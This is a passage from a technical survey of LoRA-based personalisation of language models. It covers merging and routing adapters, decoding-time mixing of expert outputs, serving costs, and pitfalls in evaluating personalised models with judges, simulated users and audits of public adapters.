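| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Merging improves on the base model by up to 20 points, but training one new adapter on the 100 examples, without using the 958 existing adapters, gains 19 of those points. The best merge adds only 1.8 points more, and only when the pool includes the new adapter. π-Tuning also trains a new adapter as part of its method.

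The base model had no examples in its prompt. A few-shot prompt would have been a useful extra baseline, because prompting with five examples beat LoraHub in 2023.

### Replacing the adapters with noise

Liu and colleagues then asked where the last 1.8 points came from. Once the new adapter was in the pool, picking the others at random worked about as well as picking the ones that scored best on the task. Next, they replaced the weights of every borrowed adapter with random numbers of the same spread and left the new adapter intact. Accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 67.5% for the real adapters. About 1.5 of the 1.8 points therefore didn't depend on anything the borrowed adapters had learned.

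Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise helps by acting as *regularisation*, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They checked this by training the new adapter with ordinary regularisers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did best at 65.9%. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, reached 65.7% at best, and small batches did worse. None came near 67.2%, so the regularisation explanation is plausible but unproven. Much of the gain may instead come from tuning the new adapter's own coefficients, since the merge can strengthen it in some matrices and weaken it in others. A developer could test this by tuning those coefficients with no other adapters present.

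The public adapters can still be useful. When the new adapter was absent, adapters chosen for their scores clearly beat randomly chosen ones, and some single adapters improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms. But a new adapter trained on 100 examples seems to provide most of the same benefit. When it was in the pool, tuning gave it by far the largest coefficient.

Liu and colleagues repeated the work on Qwen3-4B with 1,956 public adapters. The new adapter alone scored 66.8% and their merge scored 68.1%, again a small gain. The older methods were less reliable than on Llama. With only public adapters, LoraHub scored 54.2% and π-Tuning 25.3%, both below the base model's 57.8%. π-Tuning's substitute fingerprint favoured adapters that made large changes to the model, which probably interfered with one another.

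### When borrowed adapters did help

Liu and colleagues built a more favourable pool from the 62 new adapters they had trained, one for each task, to see why earlier studies had reported success. They merged each task's adapter with the adapters from other tasks that scored best on that task. These merges consistently beat merges with public adapters, so knowledge can transfer between tasks.

The benefit disappeared quickly as the merged adapters became less closely related to the target task. Liu and colleagues kept the number of merged adapters at ten and excluded the 5, 10, 15 and then 20 highest-scoring adapters from other tasks. Accuracy fell each time, until it was almost the same as with random numbers. Evidently, either the almost one thousand public adapters included too few that were closely related to these 62 tasks, or the selection methods failed to find them.

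Merging borrowed adapters also worked better than training a new one when data was scarce. With ten examples instead of 100, Liu and colleagues' merge scored 57.8%, while a new adapter scored 54.6%. Real adapters also beat random ones. This setting is closer to that of a new user, who may have made only a few choices. However, the baseline is unclear, because Liu and colleagues report the base model's accuracy as 57.8% in this test but 46.7% in the main one. The higher figure is exactly Qwen's score, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, ten examples were too few for nearly any of these methods to improve on the base model.

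Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *SCALE-LoRA*, point out that adapters relevant to a task may still combine poorly because their changes to the weights can overlap or conflict. Before adding an adapter's update, their method removes the part that points in the same direction as updates already included. It then mixes the result with the plain weighted sum. On FLAN-T5-Large with 97 adapters, this did slightly better than the weighted sum alone.

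### Facts and templates

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* that merging borrowed adapters or routing between them often fails to combine separate pieces of knowledge. These methods can succeed when the adapters' training data share a *solution template*, such as a pattern of reasoning or a piece of reusable code.

Suppose one adapter has learned that Ana's spouse is Boris, and another that Boris lives in Lima. A user asks where Ana's spouse lives. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier version of the work, analyse this case in a model with a single layer. Let v be the list of internal numbers that a question produces. The smallest rank-1 update that changes the answer to that question is

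ΔW = (new answer − old answer)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

For a different question, with internal numbers u, the update changes the output by

ΔWu = (new answer − old answer) × (v·u)/‖v‖²

The adapter therefore pushes towards the answer it was trained on, in proportion to how much the new question overlaps with its training question. The question about where Ana's spouse lives overlaps with both training questions, because it mentions Ana's spouse and asks where someone lives. If each overlap is 0.5, the merged model gets half a push towards "Boris" and half a push towards "Lima". The sum has no step that first finds Boris and then uses that result to find Lima.

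A larger coefficient on the second adapter could make the model answer "Lima", but that answer would be right about Ana only by coincidence. The adapter would also push the model towards "Lima" when the user asked where somebody else's spouse lived, because that question overlaps with the adapter's training question too.

Real models have many layers and could in principle perform the two steps one after the other, so Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion weights. They invented marriages and homes for real celebrities, trained one adapter on the marriages and another on the homes, and combined them with a routing method called Arrow. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models on questions that need both facts.

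| What they added to both adapters' training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–8.8% |
| Single facts and two-step questions about made-up people, with only the final answers | 1–11.8% |
| The same, with the reasoning for the two-step questions written out | 73.5–95.1% |
| Written-out reasoning that linked other pairs of relations, such as where a spouse studied | 43.1–92.2% |

The added written-out examples supplied a template: name the spouse, find that person's home, then answer. They were about different people, so they didn't reveal any of the answers. Both adapters needed the template, and accuracy never exceeded 35.3% when only one had the examples.

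The failure without a template may not be specific to merging. In related tests with made-up names, Chen and colleagues trained a single adapter on both sets of facts. It scored at most 8.8% for five of the models when the locations were real, and at most 3% for all six when they were invented. Fine-tuning on separate facts may be a poor way to teach a model to connect them.

Borrowed adapters can also replace a good template with a worse one. Chen and colleagues trained two adapters on easier versions of school mathematics problems, merged them in equal parts and tested them on a harder version. A general model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 5% to 10%, but a specialised mathematics model with 7 billion weights fell from 68% to 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the specialised model solves problems partly by writing code, and that adapters trained on prose solutions made it do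 this less. Training the adapters on reusable code instead helped only modestly. One merge of the smaller mathematics model reached 20%, against 18% for its base model under the same prompt, while the larger one still scored below its base model.

### What a new user can borrow

A borrowed module is most likely to help when its owner's task was nearly the same as the new user's and the new user has too few examples to train a good module. MTA meets the first condition, but a mixed collection of public adapters usually won't.

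To find out whether borrowing helps, a developer should give each of the following the same examples from the user:

- the base model, with the examples in its prompt
- a new adapter trained on the examples
- the new adapter merged with random adapters of matching size
- the new adapter merged with adapters from randomly chosen users
- the new adapter merged with adapters from similar users

If adapters with random weights do as well as trained ones, the gain comes from the extra tuning. If adapters from randomly chosen users do as well as those from similar users, the gain comes from general skill at the task, and there was no need to find people with similar tastes. For these comparisons, the developer has to tune the coefficients in the same way for every merge and test on examples not used for tuning.

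Results on tasks may not predict how well merging works for users' preferences, and it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate it. All 62 tasks in the recycling study have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. A preference for short, informal replies concerns the form of an answer and is closer to a template than to a fact, so it may survive merging better than knowledge does. The overlap between users' adapters in Sui and colleagues' work suggests that users of one assistant may also resemble one another more than contributors to a public website do.

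On the other hand, a mistake in borrowing is harder to notice. Validation examples can reveal that a merged adapter gets a sum wrong. But if the adapter carries over its previous owner's fondness for jokes, accuracy on a handful of the new user's choices won't reveal it unless some of those choices involve jokes.

Personal facts are less suited to borrowing or merging than style is. If one module has learned that a user's daughter is called Mia and another that Mia is allergic to nuts, Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the merged model to suggest a nut-free cake for the daughter's birthday. A developer would do better to put both facts in the prompt.

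## Choosing or mixing modules while the model answers

A merge applies the same mixture to every prompt, which doesn't suit someone who wants one-line answers about cooking but full derivations in mathematics. Routing and output mixing let the mixture change while the model answers. Per-Pcs also matches pieces to inputs, but then averages the results into one fixed adapter.

### Arrow

Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, introduced Arrow, the routing method that Chen and colleagues used in their tests of two-step questions. Arrow needs no training and no access to the adapters' training data. It works as follows:

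1. For each adapter and each matrix it changes, apply SVD to the delta and keep the input direction with the largest singular value. This unit vector, v, is the adapter's *prototype*, the kind of input that the adapter amplifies most.
2. When a token reaches that matrix with hidden state h, compute |v·h| for every adapter. The sign doesn't matter, because SVD could equally have returned −v.
3. Keep the k highest scores and turn them into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax: each weight is proportional to e raised to the score.
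4. Combine those k adapters with these weights, and repeat for the next layer and the next token.

Suppose three adapters have prototypes (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and h is (−2, 0.5). The scores are 2, 0.8 and 0.5. With k = 2, the first adapter gets a weight of 0.77, the second gets 0.23 and the third gets 0.

Ostapenko and colleagues trained adapters on 256 tasks and tested combinations of them on ten other tasks. They also built a smaller library by sorting the 256 tasks into ten groups by the similarity of their adapters' weights and training one adapter per group. The table shows average accuracy.

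| Model and library | Base model | Equal average | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 256 adapters | 63.8% | 64.8% | 66.6% |
| Phi-2, 10 adapters | 63.8% | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 256 adapters | 59.5% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 10 adapters | 59.5% | 64.6% | 63.9% |

Routing helped with the large library but made little difference with the small one, where it slightly hurt results on Mistral. On both models, a plain average of the ten grouped adapters beat Arrow with all 256, so a developer who can pool the training data gains more from grouping tasks well than from routing. With 256 adapters on Phi-2, a much simpler router, a classifier that set the weights once based on the whole prompt, gained 0.9 points over equal averaging, half of Arrow's gain.

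Arrow did badly with adapters that other people had made public. When Liu and colleagues applied it to 30 of them, accuracy was 47.1%, barely above the base model's 46.7%. Adding an adapter trained on the new task raised accuracy to 61.3%, still below the 65.7% that adapter scored without routing. *GenKnowSub* (2025) still uses Arrow as a component, to pick the best three of ten task modules for each token in each layer.

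The main difficulty for personalisation is that Arrow computes its weights from the text alone. Two users who type the same prompt get the same mixture unless the developer restricts each user to a chosen set of experts or adds preference weights to the scores. The prototype also describes which inputs an adapter responds to, not what it does to them. If an informal expert's delta were the exact negative of a formal expert's, both would have the same prototype, receive equal weights and cancel out. Real opposites are not exact negatives, but prototypes are still a poor way to choose between them.

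### Learned gates

A developer with some training data can learn the weights instead. In *SAMoRA* (2026), for example, a router sets the adapters' weights in each layer.

Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts*, put a gate in each block of the network. The gate joins the outputs of all the adapters into one long list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a score for each adapter, and applies a softmax. Training changes only the gates. Without a further constraint, the gates tended to settle on whichever adapter did well early in training; in one case, one of three adapters received 68% of the weight. The training loss therefore includes a balancing term, −log(q₁q₂…qₙ), where qᵢ is adapter i's average weight across the blocks. With three adapters, this term rises from 3.30 for equal weights to about 4.05 for weights of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

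The balancing term raised average accuracy on five language inference tasks from 77.6% to 78.1%. It makes less sense for a user who mostly wants one thing, because it penalises the uneven mixture that user needs.

The paper reports that the gates beat LoraHub by an average of 3.8 points on seven reasoning tasks. But its seven listed LoraHub scores average 41.0, not the 38.4 it gives, which reduces the lead to 1.2 points. Large libraries also remained a problem for the gates. In a separate test, the average score rose from 36.6 with 8 adapters to 39.4 with 48, then fell to 38.5 with 128.

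Buehler and Buehler (2024), in *X-LoRA*, used a single small network, the scaling head, to set the weights for each token and layer. They trained nine adapters for subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and protein mechanics, froze them, and trained the scaling head on a sample of the same data. A question about fracture mainly activated the mechanics adapter, while a question about pine cones activated the mechanics, reasoning and bio-inspired materials adapters. The answers were better than the base model's, but the base model had none of the adapters, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the routing.

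The scaling head needs hidden states before it can set weights. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *X-LoRA*, the system therefore runs the base model twice at each step, first without adapters and then with them.

A learned gate can also take the user into account. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two recommendation systems that do this. RecLoRA mixes a set of parallel adapters with a soft router, and iLoRA generates the experts' weights from a user's behaviour.

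### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derived a rule for mixing outputs, multi-objective decoding (MOD), from the way preference training works. If training with a penalty β has fully succeeded, the expert for reward Rᵢ gives an answer y the probability

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(Rᵢ(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Raise each expert's probability to the power of the user's preference weight wᵢ and multiply. If the preference weights add up to 1, the result is

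π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ ∝ π₀(y) × e^((w₁R₁(y) + … + wₙRₙ(y))/β)

This is exactly the model that training on the user's weighted reward would produce. The preference weights can therefore be used as mixing weights without correcting for curvature, which is an advantage over merging.

The result holds for whole answers, but nobody can compute it over every possible answer. MOD applies the rule one token at a time, choosing the token s with the highest value of

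w₁ log π₁(s) + … + wₙ log πₙ(s)

This is the same as a weighted sum of the logits, and it matches the mixing rule in Spectral Souping when the coefficients add up to 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working one token at a time may lower quality. A token can score well with every expert and still lead to a point where the experts give their highest scores to incompatible continuations.

One test of MOD used Llama 2 7B experts trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, mixing the experts' outputs with MOD gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging the experts with Rewarded Soups. Joint training still balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did. In Xie and colleagues' later Bone Soups experiments, mixing outputs did only about as well as ordinary merging. The advantage of mixing outputs probably depends on how far apart the experts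 have moved during fine-tuning.

MOD is more robust than merging when weights go outside the usual range. With weights of 5 and −4 on two experts, it still wrote coherent sentences, while the merged model repeated one word. MOD can also combine models of different sizes, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1 on coding, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and also scored higher than that model on mathematics. With equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

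### Averaging probabilities or logits

The other common rule averages the probabilities themselves and can give a different answer. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens, "Great" (as in "Great question!") or "Yes". The user weights friendliness at 0.7 and concision at 0.3.

| | "Great" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly expert | 75% | 25% |
| Concise expert | 2% | 98% |
| Averaging probabilities | 53% | 47% |
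| Averaging logits | 40% | 60% |

Averaging the probabilities gives "Great" 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.531. With averaged logits, "Great" gets 0.75^0.7 × 0.02^0.3 = 0.253 and "Yes" gets 0.25^0.7 × 0.98^0.3 = 0.377. Dividing each by their total, 0.630, gives 40% and 60%. A system that always picks the likelier token would therefore open with "Great" if it averages probabilities and "Yes" if it averages logits.

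Averaging the experts' probabilities is equivalent to picking one expert at random for each token, using the preference weights as probabilities, and sampling the token from it. Averaging logits instead means that the concise expert's 2% probability for "Great" greatly lowers the word's combined probability, even though that expert's weight is only 0.3.

### The Preference Control Model

*Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) averages the experts' next-token probabilities, but lets the weights change with each token. A small network, the Preference Control Model, takes the prompt, the answer so far and a description of the user's preferences, and outputs a non-negative weight for each relevant expert. The weights add up to 1. The system needs only the experts' probabilities, not their parameters, so in principle the experts could be closed models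 behind an API, although they have to share a vocabulary.

Zhou and colleagues recreated the six experts of Personalized Soups on Tulu-7B and controlled them with a 160-million-parameter network. They trained this controller by reinforcement learning across all eight combinations of preferences. For each preference, a reward model scored the controller's answer and a reference answer, and a Bradley–Terry formula turned the two scores into the probability that the controller's answer was better. Averaging these probabilities to get the reward kept a reward model with larger scores from dominating. With raw scores, the trained controller did worse than fixed equal weights.

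GPT-4 compared the methods on the same 50 prompts as in the original study. The figures are average win rates against the other methods.

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference Control Model | 62.0% |
| One model trained on all eight combinations | 60.9% |
| Equal mix of probabilities, no controller | 56.5% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.9% |
| Equal mix of logits, no controller | 54.6% |
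| Base model with the preferences in its prompt | 54.5% |

The controller's first place is uncertain. It won only 49.2% of direct comparisons with the jointly trained model. Its results also appear twice, once from each side of each comparison, and the two sets differ. Its win rate against the prompted model is 61.1% in one set and 53.6% in the other. Using the second set throughout lowers its average to 59.4%, behind joint training. It beats Personalized Soups in both sets, but only narrowly, with win rates of 53% to 55%.

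The equal mixes are weak evidence that averaging probabilities works better than averaging logits, although MOD's derivation suggests the opposite. Zhou and colleagues suspect that logits did worse because they aren't normalised. That can't be the full explanation, because the researchers always chose the most likely token, and adding the same constant to all of an expert's logits doesn't change which token is chosen. The experts may have been too far from the ideal that the derivation assumes.

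More recent methods differ in what they mix and when. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) trains adapters on clusters of instructions, then combines the predictions of the adapters most relevant to each input. It measures relevance by comparing gradients, which requires computing a gradient for every new input. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) has the same goal for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

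### What each choice costs to serve

A merge folded into the base weights adds no delay, but it can't share a batch with other users' merges and takes up a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion weights occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most five users' models.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the adapters separate. The server computes the base model's part, Wx, for all requests together, then adds each request's own BAx. It stores all the adapters in main memory and copies only those in use to the chip. This let one chip serve thousands of adapters, with up to four times the throughput that vLLM, a widely used serving system, then achieved with adapters. In a public demonstration, *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B from a single chip.

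Separate adapters still slow the server down. *Compress then Serve* (2024) reports that, with over 1,000 adapters, compressing them raised throughput by a factor of 1.6, to 80% of the base model's. Without compression, throughput was therefore about half the base model's. In *LoRazor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The time per token on Mistral 7B rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds, which cuts each user's speed from 28 to 12.5 tokens a second. Adapters of unequal rank slow the server further. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing them more carefully across chips allowed up to twice the throughput.

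Li and colleagues also found that a model may not need the adapter for its whole answer. On medical questions, a small Llama model could drop the adapter after generating one token, which skipped 92% of the adapter's computation during generation and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Dropping it early did more harm on school mathematics and science questions. Style might persist without the adapter, because a model tends to continue the way it began, but the study didn't test this, since all four of its tasks had right answers.

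A shared expert library should be easier to serve than private adapters because the number of modules doesn't grow with the number of users. The server can run every expert on the whole batch and multiply the outputs by each user's coefficients. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, six rank-16 experts add about 5% to the arithmetic and 29 experts add about 23%. The measured delays come from requests that use one adapter each, so a developer would have to time this setup separately.

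Mixing outputs takes the most compute and memory. If each user has three preferences, a batch of 256 requests becomes 768 sequences. Experts that are adapters can share the base weights, but each still needs its own cache of intermediate results for the conversation. Zhou and colleagues argue that mixing outputs scales better than merging, because a fixed set of experts can serve every preference in parallel. Their argument holds against merges folded into the base weights, but not against mixtures that the server applies as separate deltas.

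### Users, changes and prompts

Merging modules into the model's weights makes sense when there are very few mixtures to serve, such as a company's house style or a model on one person's phone. For thousands of users whose preferences apply to most prompts, it is better to store each user's coefficients and apply a shared library of modules within the batch.

Occasional changes of preference don't alter this, because updating a few coefficients takes almost no work. Changes during a conversation are more awkward, because the cached results for earlier text come from the old mixture, and the server has to recompute them or continue with a mismatch. If the server mixes outputs instead, each expert's cache stays valid when the coefficients change, so a user could adjust the mixture between tokens. Mixing outputs is also the only option here when the experts differ in architecture or the developer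 can't access their weights.

Routing is useful when a user's preferences depend on the prompt. This may be common, since most of the variation in the tests by Sui and colleagues came from differences between queries from the same user. A developer could start by storing two or three mixtures for each user and choosing one when a prompt arrives, which takes no more compute to serve than a fixed mixture. Token-by-token routing is worth trying if the library is large and its experts cover different subjects. With only a few experts in tone and length, a gate or controller would need the user's identity as an input and enough feedback from users to learn when their wishes change.

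## Measuring the gain to the user and the loss of general ability

A merged model can suit a user better and also get worse at arithmetic, so a developer has to test for both. Researchers usually measure the gain by asking a judge to choose between two models' answers, and the loss by running benchmarks whose questions have right answers.

### Win rates and ties

The usual win rate leaves out ties, so it doesn't show how often the two models differ. This omission matters in the human test of Bayesian Pairwise Merging, in which a researcher judged captions in two roles. Each column compares a personalised model with the uniform merge on 100 images.

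| | Picture-book role | Magazine role |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 44, 8, 48 | 84, 7, 9 |
| Win rate without ties | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Win rate with each tie as half a win | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Wins minus losses, as a share of all images | 36% | 77% |

The first model wrote a better caption for fewer than half of the images and the second for more than four-fifths, although the two results look similar when ties are excluded. The first model's rate without ties is based on only 52 decisions, and Shen and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 72.5% to 92.0%.

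Counting a tie as half a win isn't always right. Public arenas, where people vote between two anonymous models, do this, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how each tie then moves the two models' ratings closer together. That makes sense if the answers were equally good, but a user may also call a tie because both answers missed what they wanted. It is safest to report wins, losses and ties separately.

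The number of ties also depends on whether the developer asks the judge to score answers separately or compare them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model that scored answers separately gave both the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% were ties, and its effective rate of correct choices rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Fewer ties also help with rankings, since *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws. However, direct comparison can amplify some of the judge's biases.

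### Order and length

Language models that act as judges can favour an answer for its position or its length, two well-known biases noted in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026).

Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge decides on merit in 70% of pairs but picks the first answer in the other 30%. If the personalised model's answer always comes first, it wins 35% + 30% = 65% of the time. Random ordering brings this down to the correct 50%, but it also makes real differences look smaller. A model whose answers are better in 80% of pairs would win only 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

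Judging every pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent verdicts restores the 80%. This takes twice as many judgements. The dropped pairs are also probably the close ones, in which case the remaining win rate overstates how clear the difference would be to a user.

Length is harder to deal with because it can reflect a bias in the judge or a preference in the persona. A judge that favours long answers regardless of the persona will overrate a model that gives detailed answers. But if the persona specifies brevity, the judge should score the shorter answer higher, and removing the effect of length would remove the preference being tested.

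The personas used by Shen and colleagues disagreed about more than story length and reading difficulty. The researchers compared stories from the models fitted to a children's librarian and to a literary editor, keeping only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 10%. The librarian persona preferred its own model's story in 54 of 55 decided pairs, while the editor persona preferred the librarian model's story in only 5 of 49. When the stories also had to be within one school grade in reading difficulty, the counts were 33 of 33 and 3 of 34. However, the matched pairs come from only about a tenth of the 500 test prompts and may not be typical.

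### One model as user and judge

In the main tests of Bayesian Pairwise Merging, each simulated persona both made the choices that set the merging coefficients and judged the results. The inputs differed, but the same language model played the persona in both stages, so its own biases could affect both. If the model tends to prefer vivid openings whatever its persona, its choices will raise the coefficients of experts that write them, and it will then favour the merged model's responses for having them. A high win rate therefore shows that the method learned this judge's preferences, which may only partly match those of the person described.

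In one of two checks, Shen and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge the stories, and the gains over the uniform merge persisted. This judge wasn't fully independent, because it had also scored outputs during the experts' training.

Second, the researchers replaced the persona descriptions with hidden numerical weights on writing criteria. The weights for the literary persona, for example, were 30% for elegant prose, 25% each for imagery and for showing rather than telling, and 20% for avoiding overwrought writing. Personalised merges beat the uniform merge in 65.7% of decided comparisons after 100 choices and 74.7% after 500. When the researchers gradually changed the weights behind the choices from a literary editor's to a genre editor's, the resulting models did worse with the literary judge and, overall, better with the genre judge.

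This is good evidence that the merges follow the feedback, but weaker evidence that they would satisfy people, because the library's rewards and the judge used the same definitions of the criteria.

Comparisons with real people give some idea of how inaccurate simulated users can be. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer across 165 customer-service tasks. On an index from 0 to 100 of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating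 scale and its human-likeness by 55%. Newer models may do better, but greater general ability didn't reliably make a simulator more faithful.

A generous judge distorts win rates less than ratings, because a judge that overrates both answers equally still picks the same winner. A more serious problem for personalisation is that simulators fit some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users may be least informative about the people a standard assistant serves poorly, who have the most to gain from a personal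 one.

Both studies concern customer-service tasks, so their numbers don't carry over directly to tastes in prose. But the studies give developers good reason to use different models for feedback and for judging, and to have real users judge at least a sample.

### What similarity to past writing shows

The tests on LaMP don't need a simulated judge, but they measure how well a model imitates the user. In their survey of personalised alignment, Xie and colleagues distinguish predicting what a person would do from giving that person what they want, two goals that can be confused in such tests. The goals coincide in some settings. For example, a system that predicts which products someone will rate highly can also recommend products they will like. For an assistant, the goals often diverge. A student doesn't want a tutor who writes like a student, and a person who writes terse emails may want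 long explanations.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of imitation. Suppose a journalist's own headline was "Council votes to close the library". The headline "Council votes not to close the library" has the opposite meaning, but it contains all six words and adds only one, so its ROUGE-1 score, which balances precision and recall, is 0.92. "Town library faces closure after meeting" is true to the story but shares only one word in six, so it scores 0.17. Over many headlines, higher overlap probably does mean that the model has learned some of the writer's vocabulary and form, but it can't show that the writer would prefer the model's headline to another.

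### Data from real people

Some datasets record individual people's judgements. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people, who rated the answers they received. That is only about five conversations per person, which leaves little data for training and even less for testing. The Reddit summary data record which annotator made each choice, and a few annotators made thousands of choices.

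LoRe used both datasets, but only to predict people's choices. The human evidence on merged models is weaker, because the people who judged Personalized Soups and the captions applied assigned or assumed tastes. PReF's volunteers judged by their own tastes, but PReF doesn't merge weights.

A developer can't use old ratings to measure directly how good a merged model is, because people gave those ratings to other models' answers. The developer has to collect new judgements or train a reward model to stand in for each person.

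### Dong and colleagues' comparison

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested how well such stand-ins work. They compared eight approaches, mostly reward models built on Llama 2 7B, by how often each predicted which of two answers a user preferred. They used three datasets:

- P-SOUPS, the data from Personalized Soups, with six simulated users who have opposed preferences
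- Reddit summaries, with the five real annotators who had labelled the most
- PersonalLLM, in which eight existing reward models each stand in for a user

Users disagree much more in some datasets than in others. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority in 98% of comparisons in P-SOUPS, 27% in Reddit and 16% in PersonalLLM. The table gives accuracy with the most training data.

| Approach | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM |
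|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| A shared model with a learned vector for each user | 86% | 68% | 88% |
| Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |

Dong and colleagues found the largest difference between methods, 36%, on P-SOUPS, which uses simulated users. With the real annotators, the best personal method gained only 4 points over the pooled model. There was less to gain because a majority vote already matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. A method can therefore do very well on P-SOUPS but make little difference to real users who mostly agree. The poor result for prompting is probably due more to the use of a small model from 2023 than to a weakness of prompting in general.

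Averages can also hide poor results for the people who need personalisation most. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, the shared model with learned vectors reached 57%, and the user's own model reached 71%. The method with the best average accuracy was clearly worse for this user than the user's own model.

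For new users with 30 choices each, adopting the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% accuracy, no better than the pooled model's 74%. A method trained to learn from a few examples reached 83%. This is some evidence against relying on user-matching alone, though there were very few existing users to match.

Dong and colleagues then measured what they call the personalisation tax. They started from a reward model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, fine-tuned it on users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. These are the results for P-SOUPS.

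| | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| A separate model for each user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| One model for everybody | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The study's headline figure is a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but the pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost far more than the separate models. On PersonalLLM, too, the pooled model lost 9 points on both measures, while the separate models lost 4 on safety and 1 on reasoning. On the Reddit data, the separate models lost nothing on either. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of preference data, especially when the labels contradict each other, and separating the users reduced it.

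These losses are also in a reward model, which judges answers rather than writing them. An expert trained against a damaged reward model could inherit its faults, but measuring that requires testing the expert.

### Checking adapters before merging them

Aharon and colleagues ran such tests on merged language models in *Audit Before You Merge*. While preparing the study they found public adapters that were unsuitable before any merging took place, and argue that such adapters have made merging look more harmful than it is. They therefore apply two checks:

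1. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must be exactly the one in use. An adapter for Llama 3 fails the check for Llama 3.1, even though its matrices fit.
2. The delta must not be negligible. They square every entry of sBA across all the adapted matrices, add the squares and take the square root. The result, the delta norm, has to exceed 1.0.

Two of the six candidates for Llama 3.1 8B failed. One, a "code" adapter, had a norm of 0.02 and did practically nothing. The other adapter's web page listed it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3, and its norm was about 46.

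They then sampled 80 public adapters from search results, 40 each for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had a norm near zero. Most of the Mistral adapters were for versions 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well there, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that more than 90% of public adapters are broken. But a developer who picks from search results can easily end up with an adapter for the wrong base. In further samples for two smaller Llama models and a Qwen model, between 7.5% and 12.5% passed.

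The norm check needs more care in a preference library. The norm depends on how many matrices an adapter changes and how long it trained, so a threshold of 1.0 has no general meaning. A briefly trained adapter for tone could fall below it and still work. Comparing outputs with and without the adapter is a useful second test. On ten short prompts, the comparison identified the adapter that did nothing, but it missed the adapter for Llama 3, which changed the model's predictions less than the accepted mathematics adapter did.

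### What four sound adapters did to general ability

The four adapters that passed were for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Aharon and colleagues merged them and tested the result on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

| | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Plain addition | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Addition with every delta halved | 70.5% | 56.1% |
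| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

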